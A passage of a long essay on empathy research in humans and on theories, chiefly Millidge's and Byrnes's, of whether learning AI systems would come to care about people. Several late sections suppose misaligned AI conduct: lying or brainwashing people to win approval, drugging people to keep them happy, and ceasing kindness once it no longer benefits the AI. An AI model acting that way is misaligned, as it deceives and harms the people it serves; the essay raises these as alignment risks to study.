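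People can also take pleasure in a rival's bad luck. In 2011, Cikara, Matthew Botvinick and Susan Fiske scanned the brains of devoted fans of the Boston Red Sox and the New York Yankees, rival baseball teams. The fans enjoyed watching the rival team fail, even against a third team, and their ventral striatum became more active. Fans with the strongest response there also said they were more likely to do things like heckle or hit a rival fan. A failed play is much less serious than an electric shock, but the result suggests that this pleasure is linked to a willingness to cause harm.

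The insula responded less when Singer's men saw cheats in pain and when Hein's football fans saw rivals in pain, so they probably shared less of that pain. The scans don't really show that the fans simulated their rivals' pain and then turned it into pleasure. Both groups may simply have known that the other man was in pain and been pleased about it, which is also possible for someone who infers pain from a theory of mind instead of simulating it.

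An experiment by Glenn Fox and colleagues comes closer to showing that people can share someone's pain while also taking pleasure in it. When Jewish participants watched neo-Nazis in pain, their cingulate cortex and striatum responded more than when they watched people they didn't hate. But the cingulate activity doesn't show that the participants felt the neo-Nazis' pain. Fox and colleagues think it reflected how much the pain stood out to the participants.

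These experiments do show that your attitude to someone can affect how much of their pain you share. In Singer's experiment, the actors' behaviour created the attitude. In a 2016 experiment by Hein and colleagues, Swiss participants expected to get painful shocks and then learned that a stranger had given up money to spare them. When the stranger was of Balkan descent, the participants' left anterior insula afterwards responded more to the pain of a different person of Balkan descent.

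### Thinking like the other side

Negotiators often have to work out what someone wants without especially wanting them to have it. In 2008, Adam Galinsky, William Maddux, Debra Gilin and Judith White had people negotiate the sale of a petrol station. The buyer couldn't pay the seller's lowest acceptable price, so they could make a deal only by discovering other things they each wanted. For example, the seller would need a job later, and the buyer would need managers.

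In one negotiation, 76 per cent of pairs made a deal when one negotiator was asked to imagine what the other was thinking, compared with 54 per cent when asked to imagine what the other was feeling and 39 per cent when given neither instruction. In another negotiation, imagining the other side's thoughts also helped people get more for themselves, while imagining the other side's feelings helped less and could reduce their own profits.

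As with Carol's listeners, nobody knows whether Galinsky's negotiators were simulating, so this isn't clear evidence of simulation without concern. The lower profits offer some support for the idea that feeling with people makes you kinder to them, but another explanation is that thinking about feelings may distract negotiators from a good deal.

Thinking about what others want can also make people greedier. In 2006, Nicholas Epley, Eugene Caruso and Max Bazerman studied groups whose members had to divide a limited resource. After considering the other members' point of view, people said a smaller share would be fair for themselves, but then took more because they expected the others to be selfish. The effect was weaker when the members were cooperating.

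In 2013, Jason Pierce, Gavin Kilduff, Galinsky and Niro Sivanathan also found that taking a competitor's perspective made people more willing to use dishonest tactics in a negotiation, deceive a partner and cheat on a word puzzle. People treated competitors as they expected to be treated. If you imagined yourself in your opponent's place and concluded that you would cheat, the simulation would make you more suspicious of her.

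### Do you have to value someone first?

Batson's earlier experiments mostly involved a stranger whom listeners had no reason to dislike. Carol's listeners, for example, presumably wished her well before they imagined how she felt. In 2007, Batson and colleagues tested whether this prior goodwill matters. In one experiment, they separately varied how much participants valued a person in need and whether participants imagined that person's feelings. Valuing the person more and imagining their feelings each increased empathic concern, which in turn increased helping.

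In a second experiment, the researchers didn't tell participants to imagine anything and changed only how much they valued the person. Participants who valued the person more took that person's perspective more without being asked, which partly explained why they felt more concern. In *Altruism in Humans* (2011), Batson went further and treated both valuing someone's welfare and seeing that they are in need as conditions for feeling concern. On this view, you tend to take someone's perspective because you value them.

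The experiments don't quite prove that you have to value someone first. Imagining the person's feelings increased concern independently of valuing them, and participants who valued the person less probably didn't wish them harm. But if Batson is right, caring starts before simulation. You imagine Carol lying at home with her textbooks because you already care what happens to her, and imagining it may make you care more. A torturer could imagine it just as well without feeling concern, because he didn't care about her to begin with.

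Hein's Swiss participants began to respond more to Balkan strangers after one of those strangers had paid to spare the participants pain. Nobody had asked the participants to imagine how a Balkan stranger felt. Simulating others in childhood may still be how people often come to value them.

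## Would a learning system that models others by analogy with itself come to care by default?

If Batson is right that people take someone's perspective because they already value her, we still need to explain why they value her. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks this may be a by-product of how brains learn. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (Millidge, 2023) argues that an animal that learns to predict what will be good or bad for itself will automatically apply some of those predictions to other animals. Evolution could then strengthen or suppress this tendency, but it wouldn't have had to build a special mechanism for concern like the one Nichols proposes. An AI that learned in the same way might start to care about people without anyone having designed it to.

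### How a reward could spill over

Brains get only a few basic reward signals, such as pain or the pleasure of eating when hungry, but an animal can find itself in an endless variety of situations. On Millidge's account, the brain therefore has to learn a world model, which compresses sensory input into a manageable set of features. It also has to learn a reward model, which uses those features to predict how rewarding a situation will be, even if the animal has only imagined it. This lets you predict that touching a hot kettle will hurt, even if you have never done it.

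Compression lets reward predictions carry over from yourself to other people. Millidge points out that having one concept of a burn for yourself and a separate one for everybody else would take at least twice the storage and twice the experience to learn. It is more efficient to have one concept and keep track of whose burn it is. "My palm is on the kettle" and "her palm is on the kettle" then have most of their features in common. A reward model that has learned to predict something terrible in the first case will predict something fairly bad in the second, even if a colleague's burn has never hurt you. This is strictly speaking an error, but Millidge thinks it is also the beginning of empathy.

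Millidge says the theory is close to simulation theory and to Preston and de Waal's perception-action model. But it only requires you to represent your colleague's burn much as you would your own, not to run your decision-making in her place. Millidge also separates it sharply from mindreading, which any good enough world model should learn because predicting other people is so useful. AIXI, an idealised agent from theoretical computer science, could simulate your mind perfectly and still be completely unmoved by your distress.

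The theory does help explain why you would run the tap for your colleague and not just go back to your desk. Someone who plans ahead uses the reward model to score imagined futures. If you imagine sitting at your desk while she is still in pain, that future gets a bad score even though you wouldn't be there to see it. You could still avoid the bad score by not thinking about her. A commenter on Millidge's essay admits to not thinking about how hamburgers are made, since doing so would make them much less appealing.

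Millidge expects empathy to vary in degree and to be strongest towards those most like ourselves, and says that studies of people's feelings towards in-groups and other species support this. But the Kansas women in Batson's experiment felt more concern for a puppy than for a fellow student, which is hard to explain by similarity alone. Millidge also cites a study of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian adolescents, whose brains at first responded empathically to both sides and then damped the response to the other side. That fits the idea that empathy is a default people learn to override, although a specially evolved mechanism could work that way too.

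Psychopathy is harder for the theory to explain. Millidge suggests that psychopathic people have faulty reward models in general, so their responses to their own experiences are weaker and less carries over to other people. But Decety's prisoners who scored high on psychopathy responded strongly when they imagined being hurt themselves, so their responses to their own pain don't seem to have been weak.

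### Is it more efficient to care?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, put forward a similar idea in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said companies should try to build AI that cares about sentient life. He thinks this may be easier than building AI that cares only about humans, since the AI would be sentient too. He mentioned mirror neurons and people's empathy for animals, and suggested that empathy emerges from modeling others with the circuit we use for ourselves, "because that's the most efficient thing to do".

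Patel questioned the goal more than the mechanism. He argued that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them, so an AI that cared about all sentient life might not give humans much priority. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion.

The blog post *We are nowhere near AGI. That's bad* interprets Sutskever as predicting that AI *will* care about sentient beings, because real intelligence may require empathy. His own claim was weaker, since he presented care for sentient life as something developers still had to achieve. Later in the interview, he said that how evolution gave people social desires, such as wanting others to think well of them, was a mystery for which he knew of no good hypothesis. This doesn't contradict his earlier remarks, because wanting to be liked is different from caring about someone, but he evidently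 doesn't think that shared circuits explain all of people's social motives.

A forum essay, *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?*, tries to explain how the sharing might work. Our ancestors needed to predict other apes, for example whether Thag would return a gift of mammoth meat. The essay suggests that they later used the same circuits to predict themselves, which reverses the usual order in simulation theory. It adds that people tend to do and feel what they predict they will. In its computing analogy, your prediction that Thag will be happy goes to the same memory address as predictions about your own happiness. Another circuit reads that address and makes you happy unless a flag marks the prediction as being about someone else, so empathy would be on by default.

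The author doubts this. People usually have to switch on their reasoning about what others think, so if that reasoning feeds into shared feeling, it is odd for shared feeling to be on by default. The author also isn't sure that circuits trained by reward would respond to predictions about oneself. And a brain that can tell whose happiness it is predicting could presumably learn when to set the flag, which a chess player would have to do for the whole game.

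Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued in 2009, in *Sympathetic Minds*, that an AI needn't understand people by analogy with itself. He thinks humans predict one another by using their own brains as models, and that sharing feelings was a short evolutionary step from there. But humans have little choice, because they can't quickly rewire their brains to do the job better. An AI could run a separate model of a person, using different algorithms if they worked better, without mixing that person's states with its own. His example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which models people as machines with levers to pull.

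Millidge would agree with Yudkowsky about the paperclip-maker. If an agent can check any imagined future directly against a fixed goal, it doesn't need to learn a reward model, so it has no learned reward that could generalize to other people's states. But Millidge thinks real AIs are unlikely to be able to do this, because nobody can write down the value of every situation in advance. Developers will probably have AIs learn to estimate it.

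Caring by default seems plausible for such a system, but an AI would also need experiences that resemble ours. Millidge hopes that learning from human writing will bring an AI's representation of people closer to its representation of itself, but admits that living in a data centre is very different from having a body. If the worst thing that ever happens to an AI is failing a task, it might feel for people who fail exams but not for people who burn their hands.

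### Tofu, feta and Ahmed's lunch

*Against empathy-by-default* (Byrnes, 2024) argues that Millidge's argument is plainly wrong, because the brain would soon notice its mistake. Tofu and feta are both foods, they look similar, and you can pick up either with a fork, so a child who loves tofu may expect to like feta. The resemblance stops mattering with the first bite, or sooner if somebody explains that feta isn't tofu. Adults have separate opinions about the two, and liking one no longer affects how much they like the other.

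Byrnes then compares eating tofu himself with watching his friend Ahmed eat it. Byrnes tastes the tofu and feels full only when he eats it himself. His world model has to distinguish these situations, or he wouldn't know when to chew. His reward model can then learn to value them differently. Whenever it predicts a pleasant meal because Ahmed is eating, Byrnes gets no meal, and the next prediction is lower. A baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but Byrnes thinks this sort of effect "doesn't even last five minutes".

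Byrnes accepts that a person's own situation and someone else's will still share features. For example, some of the same neurons probably represent tofu no matter who is eating it. He also thinks that people simulate one another by default, and denies only that this makes them kind. If he is right, finding the same brain activity during a person's own pain and someone else's would show that they represent the two similarly, but not that they care about both.

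Byrnes had raised this objection, with chocolate instead of tofu, in the comments on Millidge's essay. Millidge conceded much of it, saying that people do lose some of their empathy with age and experience and stop reacting to things they have seen many times. (The people in Ashar's experiment who listened to sad biographies day after day also became less responsive.) Millidge suspects that where empathy lasts, the brain does something more with the signal, such as checking whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then producing a real reward or punishment.

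Millidge also agreed with another commenter that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect from an AI. He sees the effect as something developers could use to train an AI to care more reliably. So both men think lasting concern takes more than shared features, and they disagree mostly about whether the spillover is a useful start.

A bite of food gives you immediate and unambiguous feedback, which weakens the tofu comparison. When your colleague burns her hand, you hear a cry, you may wince, and she may snap at you if you just stand there, so it is less obvious that your brain would learn that her pain has no bad consequences for you.

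### The argument in three weights

A very small reward model shows how far each side is right. Suppose it has three features, "pain", "self" and "other", each either present or absent. Each feature has a weight that starts at zero, and the model predicts the reward by adding up the weights of the features that are present. Whenever a prediction is wrong, the model changes those weights by equal amounts until the prediction is right.

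First, the agent experiences only its own pain, which has a reward of −1. "Pain" and "self" are both present, so each ends up with a weight of −1/2. The agent then sees someone else in pain. "Self" is absent and "other" still has a weight of zero, so the model predicts a reward of −1/2. This is the spillover Millidge describes. The agent expects another's pain to be half as bad as its own, although nobody has ever rewarded it for caring.

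Next, the agent learns that another's pain brings it a reward of 0, while still having pains of its own. The table gives the weights and predictions at each stage.

| Learned from | Weight of "pain" | Weight of "self" | Weight of "other" | Predicted reward, own pain | Predicted reward, another's pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own pain | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
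| Own pain and another's | −1/3 | −2/3 | +1/3 | −1 | 0 |

The spillover disappears, as Byrnes says it should. If the agent alternates between seeing another's pain and having its own, the spillover shrinks to a quarter of its size each round, from −1/2 to −1/8 to −1/32.

But "pain" is present in both situations and still has a negative weight. The model now predicts zero for another's pain because the positive weight on "other" cancels the negative weight on "pain". If the agent met a new kind of creature and didn't classify it as "other", it would again predict something bad (−1/3) when that creature was in pain.

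This example is a little unfair to Millidge, because the agent has never had a moment without pain. Suppose that, before it learns anything about others, it also has painless moments with a reward of 0. "Self" is present whether or not the agent is in pain, so "self" can't be what makes pain bad. The weights settle at −1 for "pain" and 0 for "self". The agent now predicts that another's pain will be exactly as bad as its own.

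If it then meets other people, some in pain and some not, no set of three weights can get all four situations right. When the four are equally common, the weights with the smallest total squared error are −1/2, −1/4 and +1/4, so the system keeps predicting −1/4 for another's pain. Spillover can therefore persist despite correction if the model is too crude to represent whose pain it is.

The agent also makes worse predictions about itself. For instance, it expects only −3/4 from its own pain and −1/4 from painless moments. A fourth feature, "my pain", would fix every error and also remove the last of the sympathy. A brain or a large neural network can easily represent one more feature. Millidge expects more powerful models to have broader empathy, but also allows that they may draw finer distinctions, which would end the empathy in this example.

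### What could keep the spillover alive?

Adults still wince when they see someone get hurt, and many of them help. If Byrnes is right about how learning works, either something must be stopping people's brains from correcting the spillover, or people must have another reason to care.

Maybe the brain doesn't make the correction. The agent in the example would keep its prediction of −1/2 if it never updated its weights after seeing someone else in pain. An AI's developers could arrange this by ending its training early, though Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, thinks stopping all updates to what the AI wants would be too crude. He suggests that the relevant part of the human brain updates only when it senses a person, so people learn compassion when others are physically present and don't unlearn it when they think about people who are far away.

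An agent could also protect its own concern. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes so that he won't come to want them, and someone who cares about animals might turn down a job in a slaughterhouse so that they won't stop caring. But an agent has to care already to do this on purpose. A baby can't plan to preserve its fondness for other people's hugs, and it would lose that fondness before it was old enough to make such a plan.

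Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, now thinks he overstated how much blocked correction explains. By itself, he says, it produces phobias and risk aversion, not niceness. For example, someone who has avoided dogs since being bitten once never has the experiences that could correct the fear, but the fear doesn't make them kind. Blocking correction also preserves whatever mistakes the agent made early on. If it once mistook a squeaky hinge for a crying child, it might feel concern for hinges for the rest of its life.

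Byrnes also sees a dilemma for anyone who wants to use this in an AI. If the AI keeps updating its feelings, it will eventually reach situations where the training signal no longer matches what its developers meant. If it stops updating them, its understanding of the world will keep changing until the old feelings no longer mean what they did. He finds both options intuitively unacceptable, but leans towards letting the AI continue to update, as people do.

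You could make the mistaken prediction true instead of protecting it. Suppose your wince at your colleague's burn is itself unpleasant, and your brain counts this as a real punishment. Then your brain was right to predict that her burn would be bad for you. In the three-weight example, if the wince is exactly as bad as the agent predicted, there is no error to correct and the −1/2 remains. But a feeling that depends entirely on the prediction is unlikely to last. If the wince is only 90 per cent as bad as predicted, the next prediction will be a little lower, the next wince will be weaker, and the feeling will fade away.

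Millidge thinks the wince comes from a second system, centred on the amygdala, which learns to predict when the body will need to flinch and responds to another person's pain as if it signalled harm to the observer's own body. That may be right, but this system should also learn from its errors, since the predicted harm never comes. The same problem would then arise one step earlier, in the system that produces the wince.

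The feeling would last if another's pain were unpleasant regardless of what the agent had predicted. Byrnes proposes that people have a built-in "Sympathy Reward", so that believing a friend is suffering is itself a punishment. If that punishment were −0.3, the agent's prediction would settle at −0.3, and further learning would keep it there. This solves the problem, but the agent no longer cares by default, because evolution or a programmer had to make others' feelings part of its reward. Such a built-in reward is close to Nichols's Concern Mechanism. Byrnes now says that what matters is "pointing the reward function at the right thing", by which he means the belief that someone else is happy.

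Without any such reward, other people's welfare might still predict your own. A commenter on Byrnes's 2024 essay points out that the young of very social animals depend on others, so they do better when those around them do well. If the agent soon suffered the same pain itself after one in five of the pains it saw in others, it would learn to predict −0.2 on average. Hein's Swiss participants may have learned something similar about people of Balkan descent after a stranger from that group spared them pain.

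Byrnes doesn't think concern learned through depending on others would outlast the dependence. He wasn't allowed to drive as a child, but he started without a second thought once he was old enough. Teenagers are famously unmoved by their parents' happiness, even while their parents are still feeding them. And someone who is kind only because it benefits them may betray you when it no longer does.

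Matthew Barnett replied in the same discussion that people don't drop their principles so quickly. In a society with good laws, most people learn that they don't benefit from hurting others, and come to believe that doing so is wrong. When circumstances change, they keep believing this for a while, though they would eventually adopt other principles.

Barnett is probably right about people, since many stay honest when nobody could catch them. But a very capable AI might need people much less than people need one another. Byrnes would expect such an AI to stop being kind soon after kindness stopped benefiting it, and even on Barnett's account its principles could eventually change.

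### Systems that learn from people

Large language models seem to be a counterexample to Byrnes, because they are often considerate and nobody gave them a Sympathy Reward. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), replies that the models get nearly all their abilities from imitating people, and most people aren't ruthless. If people usually comfort someone who has burned her hand, a model that predicts what people write will produce comforting words too, without needing any pain of its own. He expects AIs to be callous by default if they instead find their own ways to maximise a reward.

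A commenter objected that developers increasingly train language models by reward as well as by imitation, and that these models might keep the human-like goals they learned by imitation. Imitation might even copy whatever lets people invent things without being ruthless.

Byrnes imagines millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years, where they make as much scientific progress as humanity has. They would have needed some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks it would have to select for what achieves goals. Over the centuries, that selection would dilute what they had learned from people.

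This is the tofu argument on a much larger scale, in which whatever earns no reward gradually disappears. It would apply to kindness only if kindness didn't help the models make progress. Scientists who cheat and sabotage one another get less done, so some cooperation would probably survive in the box. It is much less certain that the models would still care about anyone who couldn't help them.

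## What mechanism could turn a simulated feeling into a lasting motive?

Byrnes thinks a brain would soon learn to stop minding a colleague's burn unless an inborn drive kept the response going. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (first posted in 2024, last revised in May 2026) proposes how such a drive might work. Byrnes trained as a physicist and says he taught himself neuroscience largely to solve this problem.

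### How could an inborn drive recognise someone else's pain?

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. One, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts with almost no knowledge and learns from experience. The other is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, which produce basic rewards such as the pleasure of eating when you are hungry.

An inborn drive to care about your colleague would have to be in the hypothalamus or brainstem, but everything you know about her, and about kettles and burns, is in the part of the brain that learns. Genes can't specify in advance which of your neurons will come to represent "she has burned her palm", and the neurons don't come with labels. An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* compares this knowledge to a huge list of entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". The right entry has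 to set off a reaction in the hypothalamus, even though the hypothalamus doesn't represent kettles or colleagues.

An essay in Asterisk describes this as a version of the symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for the problem of what connects the symbols in a thinking system to the things they stand for. Just saying that the brain learns the connection doesn't solve the problem, because the brain would need some signal that marked the right moments, and whatever produced that signal would already have to detect that your colleague was in pain.

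### Four ingredients

Byrnes starts with inborn detectors. The brainstem has its own crude visual system that reacts to simple patterns, such as a skittering spider. It can react to a centipede by mistake or miss a venomous spider that sits still. Byrnes thinks nearly all animals also have detectors for their own species, since they have inborn ways of mating, fighting and caring for their young. In people, these would respond to faces, voices and ways of walking. When your colleague comes into the kitchen, they trigger what he calls the "social attention reflex", a fast, involuntary shift of attention.

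These detectors register that somebody is there, but not how she feels, so Byrnes adds learned predictors. You get nervous when someone tells you there is a spider behind you, though no inborn detector could recognize a spider from a sentence. He thinks small groups of cells, mostly in and around the amygdala and striatum, each learn to predict one bodily reaction. When a spider makes your heart race, the predictor for arousal strengthens its links with whatever you are thinking about, including the concept of a spider. Later, the concept alone can make your heart race.

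The third ingredient is control over attention and learning. You can picture a beach while looking at a wall, because your visual imagination can disconnect from your eyes. Byrnes thinks your concepts of bodily feelings can disconnect from your body in the same way. While you attend to your own body, your concept of pain is active only if something hurts, but reading about a heroine in agony may also activate it.

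He therefore proposes a predictor that takes these concepts as input and learns which one goes with actual pain. It learns only while you are attending to your own body. If it also learned while you were reading, it would repeatedly pair the heroine's agony with your own physical comfort, and its predictions would get worse.

When your colleague's palm touches the hot kettle, your social attention reflex briefly pulls your attention away from your own body. Your thoughts about her then determine which of your concepts of feelings become active. You have learned from your own injuries that being hurt goes with hissing and snatching your hand away, so seeing her do this activates your concept of pain. The predictor responds much as it would if you were hurt. Its signal passes through a gate that opens only during the reflex, so the hypothalamus can react to it as a sign of someone else's pain.

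Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation", but says the name may overstate it. You don't have to take the other person's perspective, and the simulation may be just a learned association between how they look and the concept of a feeling. It resembles Goldman's low-level simulation more than anything Gordon or Heal describes. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes distinguishes it from ordinary empathy, which often takes effort and lasts longer. He suggests that ordinary empathy begins when the signal is strong enough and lasts long enough for your own feelings to change to match the other person's.

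### Why doesn't the brain correct the mistake?

This predictor learns only while you are attending to your own body, and the reflex has just stopped you from doing that. So when the predictor signals pain and your palm is fine, the error goes uncorrected, and Byrnes's tofu argument does not rule this mechanism out. The next time you burn yourself, learning is on again and the predictor is right.

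However, he protects only the reading of her feelings this way. Your brain keeps learning what is good or bad for you, so her pain will keep seeming bad only if the hypothalamus responds to the signal with a real punishment.

In *Social drives 1* (November 2025), Byrnes explains why the punishment has to respond to thoughts as well as sights. If only the sight of a spider were punishing, you would learn to shut your eyes, because you would feel better immediately. Shutting them doesn't help if the belief that a spider is near is punishing too. Similarly, going back to your desk doesn't help if the thought of your colleague's burn is punishing.

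A reader objected that the brain could instead protect itself by unlearning whatever leads you to think she is in pain. Byrnes replied that people form beliefs about the world by predicting what will happen, not by choosing the ones that feel best. You can't stop believing she was burned just because the belief is unpleasant, although you can think about something else.

### From her pain to your reward

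So far the hypothalamus has only a signal that someone else seems to be in pain, which a torturer would have too. Byrnes adds a setting that marks the other person as a friend or an enemy. You find a friend's pleasure rewarding and her displeasure punishing, and the reverse for an enemy. The effect grows with your level of arousal, which tracks how much seems to be at stake. Even if you like your neighbour and your boss equally, your boss's bad mood will probably affect you more.

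Byrnes gives no equation, but you could write a rough version like this:

reward = arousal × friend (+1) or enemy (−1) × how pleased the other person seems

Suppose your colleague's displeasure counts as −0.8 and your arousal is 0.5. If she is a friend, your reward is their product, −0.4, and it rises to zero when her hand stops hurting. If she is an enemy, your reward is +0.4, and you have a reason to leave the tap alone. Byrnes adds that very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself, which the multiplication leaves out. Hume's spectator, overcome with horror at an execution, may be in that state.

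Unlike Nichols, Byrnes explains how such a mechanism could recognise distress, and he adds a switch that turns concern into spite. He is vaguer about what sets the switch, but he suspects that people start to count as friends partly because good things happen to you while you are thinking about them, as when somebody feeds you. This fits well with Hein's finding that Swiss participants responded more to Balkan strangers after one of those strangers had spared them pain.

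In 2025, Byrnes divided the circuit's rewards into four kinds, according to whether the other person is a friend and whether she is thinking about you.

| | She isn't thinking about you | She is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want her to be happy | Approval Reward: you want her to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want her to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight with her |

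The same mechanism accounts for the right-hand column. When someone walks up to you and says "hey", your detectors respond strongly, and whatever they feel at that moment is probably about you. After many such moments, you come to want people to feel good about you in particular. Byrnes thinks this also explains why helping can leave people feeling better than they did before they saw anyone suffer. Sympathy Reward alone would only relieve their distress, but imagining being admired for helping is also pleasant.

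Byrnes answers the objection that helping for a reward isn't altruistic by distinguishing the reward, which is a signal in the brain, from the desire it produces. On his account, you come to want whatever you were thinking of just before the reward came, and you want it as an end in itself. If you were thinking of your colleague's hand getting better, you come to want her hand to get better. This is a reasonable answer, since a desire produced by a reward need not be a desire for the reward. But the twinge you feel at her injury is a punishment, and it could also teach you to want not to think about her. You would then take a pill that removed both the twinge and the memory.

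### Looking away, dehumanising and teddy bears

Byrnes expects that people will often end the punishment of seeing someone suffer by interfering with the circuit that produces it, instead of helping. The easiest way is to ignore the person. They can also look at her without reacting to her as a person, for example by concentrating on a deformity or thinking of her as a machine. Or they can come to see her as an enemy, as unimportant, or as doing perfectly well. He thinks people do all of these through motivated reasoning, so they may dehumanise someone because her suffering would otherwise upset them.

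The people who avoided Cameron's cards about refugee children seem to have taken the easiest option. Byrnes is more puzzled that anyone attends to a suffering friend at all. He suggests that people do so because they like to think of themselves as compassionate, because anxiety draws their attention back to bad things, and because they have other drives, such as love. If he is right, Sympathy Reward alone doesn't reliably produce concern.

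The circuit can also respond when it shouldn't. Its detectors are crude, so a teddy bear can set them off. Byrnes's real-life example is Blake Lemoine, who tried to help LaMDA, a Google language model he believed was sentient. Sympathy for a person can also be misguided. The circuit responds to how people seem to feel, so it gives you some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against her wishes. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually outweighs this motive, because you also care what she would think of you.

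### How good is the evidence?

Byrnes is confident about the inborn detectors and the learned predictors, and feels fairly good about the control of attention and the brief simulation. He calls the circuit for compassion and spite much more speculative, and "oversimplified at best". In May 2026 he rewrote the middle of his account to remove what he called errors and muddled thinking. He also doesn't know where most of the parts are. He guesses that the predictor that reads out feelings is in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex, or perhaps the insula, but says he really doesn't know.

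That guess fits the many findings that the insula and cingulate cortex respond to other people's pain, and the cells in Carrillo's rats that responded to both kinds of pain. But Preston and de Waal's model predicts these too. The football fans who enjoyed a rival's failure seem to be better evidence for it, since few other theories include a switch between compassion and spite. However, the circuit should register an enemy's pain before switching to spite, yet the insula responded less to cheats and rivals in pain, perhaps because the men paid them less attention.

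The Vienna experiments with a fake painkiller don't fit Byrnes's account neatly. The reflex is supposed to disconnect your concepts of feelings from the present state of your body, so it isn't obvious why dulling your own pain for an hour should make someone else's pain seem less unpleasant. The pill might weaken the punishment instead, but Byrnes would have to add that to his theory.

People who have never felt pain are less of a problem for Byrnes's account. They can't have learned which concept goes with pain, but the circuit needs only a sign that someone is pleased or displeased. Autistic people may also fit the account. Byrnes suggests that many of them find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it, so their circuit is seldom active when someone is thinking about them. They would then crave admiration less than other people do but feel about as much compassion. In Wang's study, students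 with more autistic traits reported only slightly less concern.

The hardest cases for Byrnes are probably those in which the other person feels nothing. He says that social instincts can respond directly only to what somebody seems to be feeling. Yet if your colleague faints, you will worry about her more, and mice will groom and revive an unconscious cagemate. You may be imagining how your colleague will feel when she wakes up. It is harder to believe that a mouse does this, though Byrnes allows for other social drives besides this circuit.

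The theory has so many adjustable parts that it is hard to test from behaviour. When a reader asked how people can pity an injured enemy, Byrnes answered that the friend-or-enemy setting can flip within a second or two as attention moves from one aspect of a person to another. The reader then proposed experiments, including one that would record people's facial muscles while prompting them to think alternately about someone's admirable and blameworthy sides. Byrnes candidly replied that he doubted this was worth doing because he could easily explain either result, but that also means neither result would support the theory.

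He puts more hope in anatomy. Researchers could find the cells that detect faces or other signs of one's own species, trace where they send signals, and study each destination in turn. It would count against his proposal if none of those destinations shifted attention away from the body, or if the predictors kept learning while an animal watched another in pain. The hypothalamus is too small and deep for fMRI to pick out easily, so most of this work will have to be done in animals.

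The Asterisk essay describes the theory as promising but "far from validated in its details". The evidence the essay cites comes almost entirely from animals and concerns the general framework. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes expects inborn drives to be. Catherine Dulac's laboratory has identified hypothalamic circuits in mice that make isolation unpleasant and company attractive.

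Songbirds provide the closest parallel to switching learning off. When a young bird practises alone, its dopamine neurons signal how close each note comes to the song it is copying. When it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so the bird performs without learning. This shows that a brain can turn off correction in a particular social situation, but nobody has yet shown that human brains do this when people see someone in pain.

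### Could you build the same drives into an AI?

Byrnes wants to understand these drives because he expects AI developers to eventually build systems that learn the way he thinks the brain does, with a reward function that programmers have to write. He argues that if people can sometimes bring about good things, an AI with sufficiently similar motives could too, and that if people can't, we have no hope anyway. The plan depends on developers building such systems and knowing what to put in the reward function. The Asterisk essay points out that his account of the brain has little bearing on AI safety if language models turn out to be enough.

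He doesn't want to copy human drives exactly. They have always operated in human bodies and cultures, at human speed, so they might produce quite different behaviour in a machine. They also include bloodlust and status-seeking. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, from July 2026, suggests locking the friend-or-enemy setting on "friend", which would remove spite. Such an AI could still stand up to a bully out of sympathy for the victims.

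If an AI uses its own feelings to read other people's, leaving out an emotion may make it worse at recognising that emotion in people. Byrnes thinks it might need a little spite, or some only during training. Programmers could instead let the AI watch a lot of video of people, then find its concepts of their emotions and label them by hand. The AI wouldn't need to feel the emotions itself, but the programmers would still have to decide whether to keep updating its reactions as its understanding changed.

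Designers would also have to choose what sets off the AI's detectors. Byrnes would tune them to human faces and voices and leave out animals. He expects the AI to treat animals well because people want it to, which seems optimistic given how people treat many animals now. If the detectors were too narrow, the AI might be as indifferent to some people as most of us are to bacteria, and if they were too broad, it might spend resources caring for teddy bears.

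Even sympathy for the right beings could go badly wrong. A powerful AI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Byrnes would add Approval Reward, which in people supports pride in being honest and respecting others' wishes. But an AI that wanted approval might lie to get it, or brainwash people into adoring it. He thinks some balance between sympathy and approval rewards should work, but doesn't know what it is. His *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) also denies that giving an AI Approval Reward is "definitely a great plan".

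Byrnes's favourite version in July 2026 was an AI with the temperament of a disagreeable nerd. It would hate being confused, take pride in working out what is true, and tell people what it found even when they didn't want to hear it. People would ask it how to protect the world from other, more dangerous AIs. Byrnes says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that every other plan he can think of seems worse.

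## What happens when artificial agents are built to simulate or share others' states?

Byrnes's circuit is still only a proposal, but researchers have built much simpler agents that read or share one another's states. These agents are useful even if they feel nothing, because a programmer can give an agent knowledge of another's need without a stake in it, or the reverse. Batson couldn't do this with the students who listened to Carol.

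*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) reports the most direct test. It is based on Frans de Waal's experiments with capuchin monkeys, in which a mesh separated two monkeys and the one that could reach food shared it. In the simplest simulation, an agent called the Possessor can reach food and another called the Partner can't. Each is either fed or hungry. At every step the Possessor either eats the food, which leaves it fed, or passes it to the Partner, which leaves the Partner fed. A fed agent that gets no food has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry, and a hungry agent stays hungry until it gets food. The run ends if either agent is hungry for ten consecutive steps.

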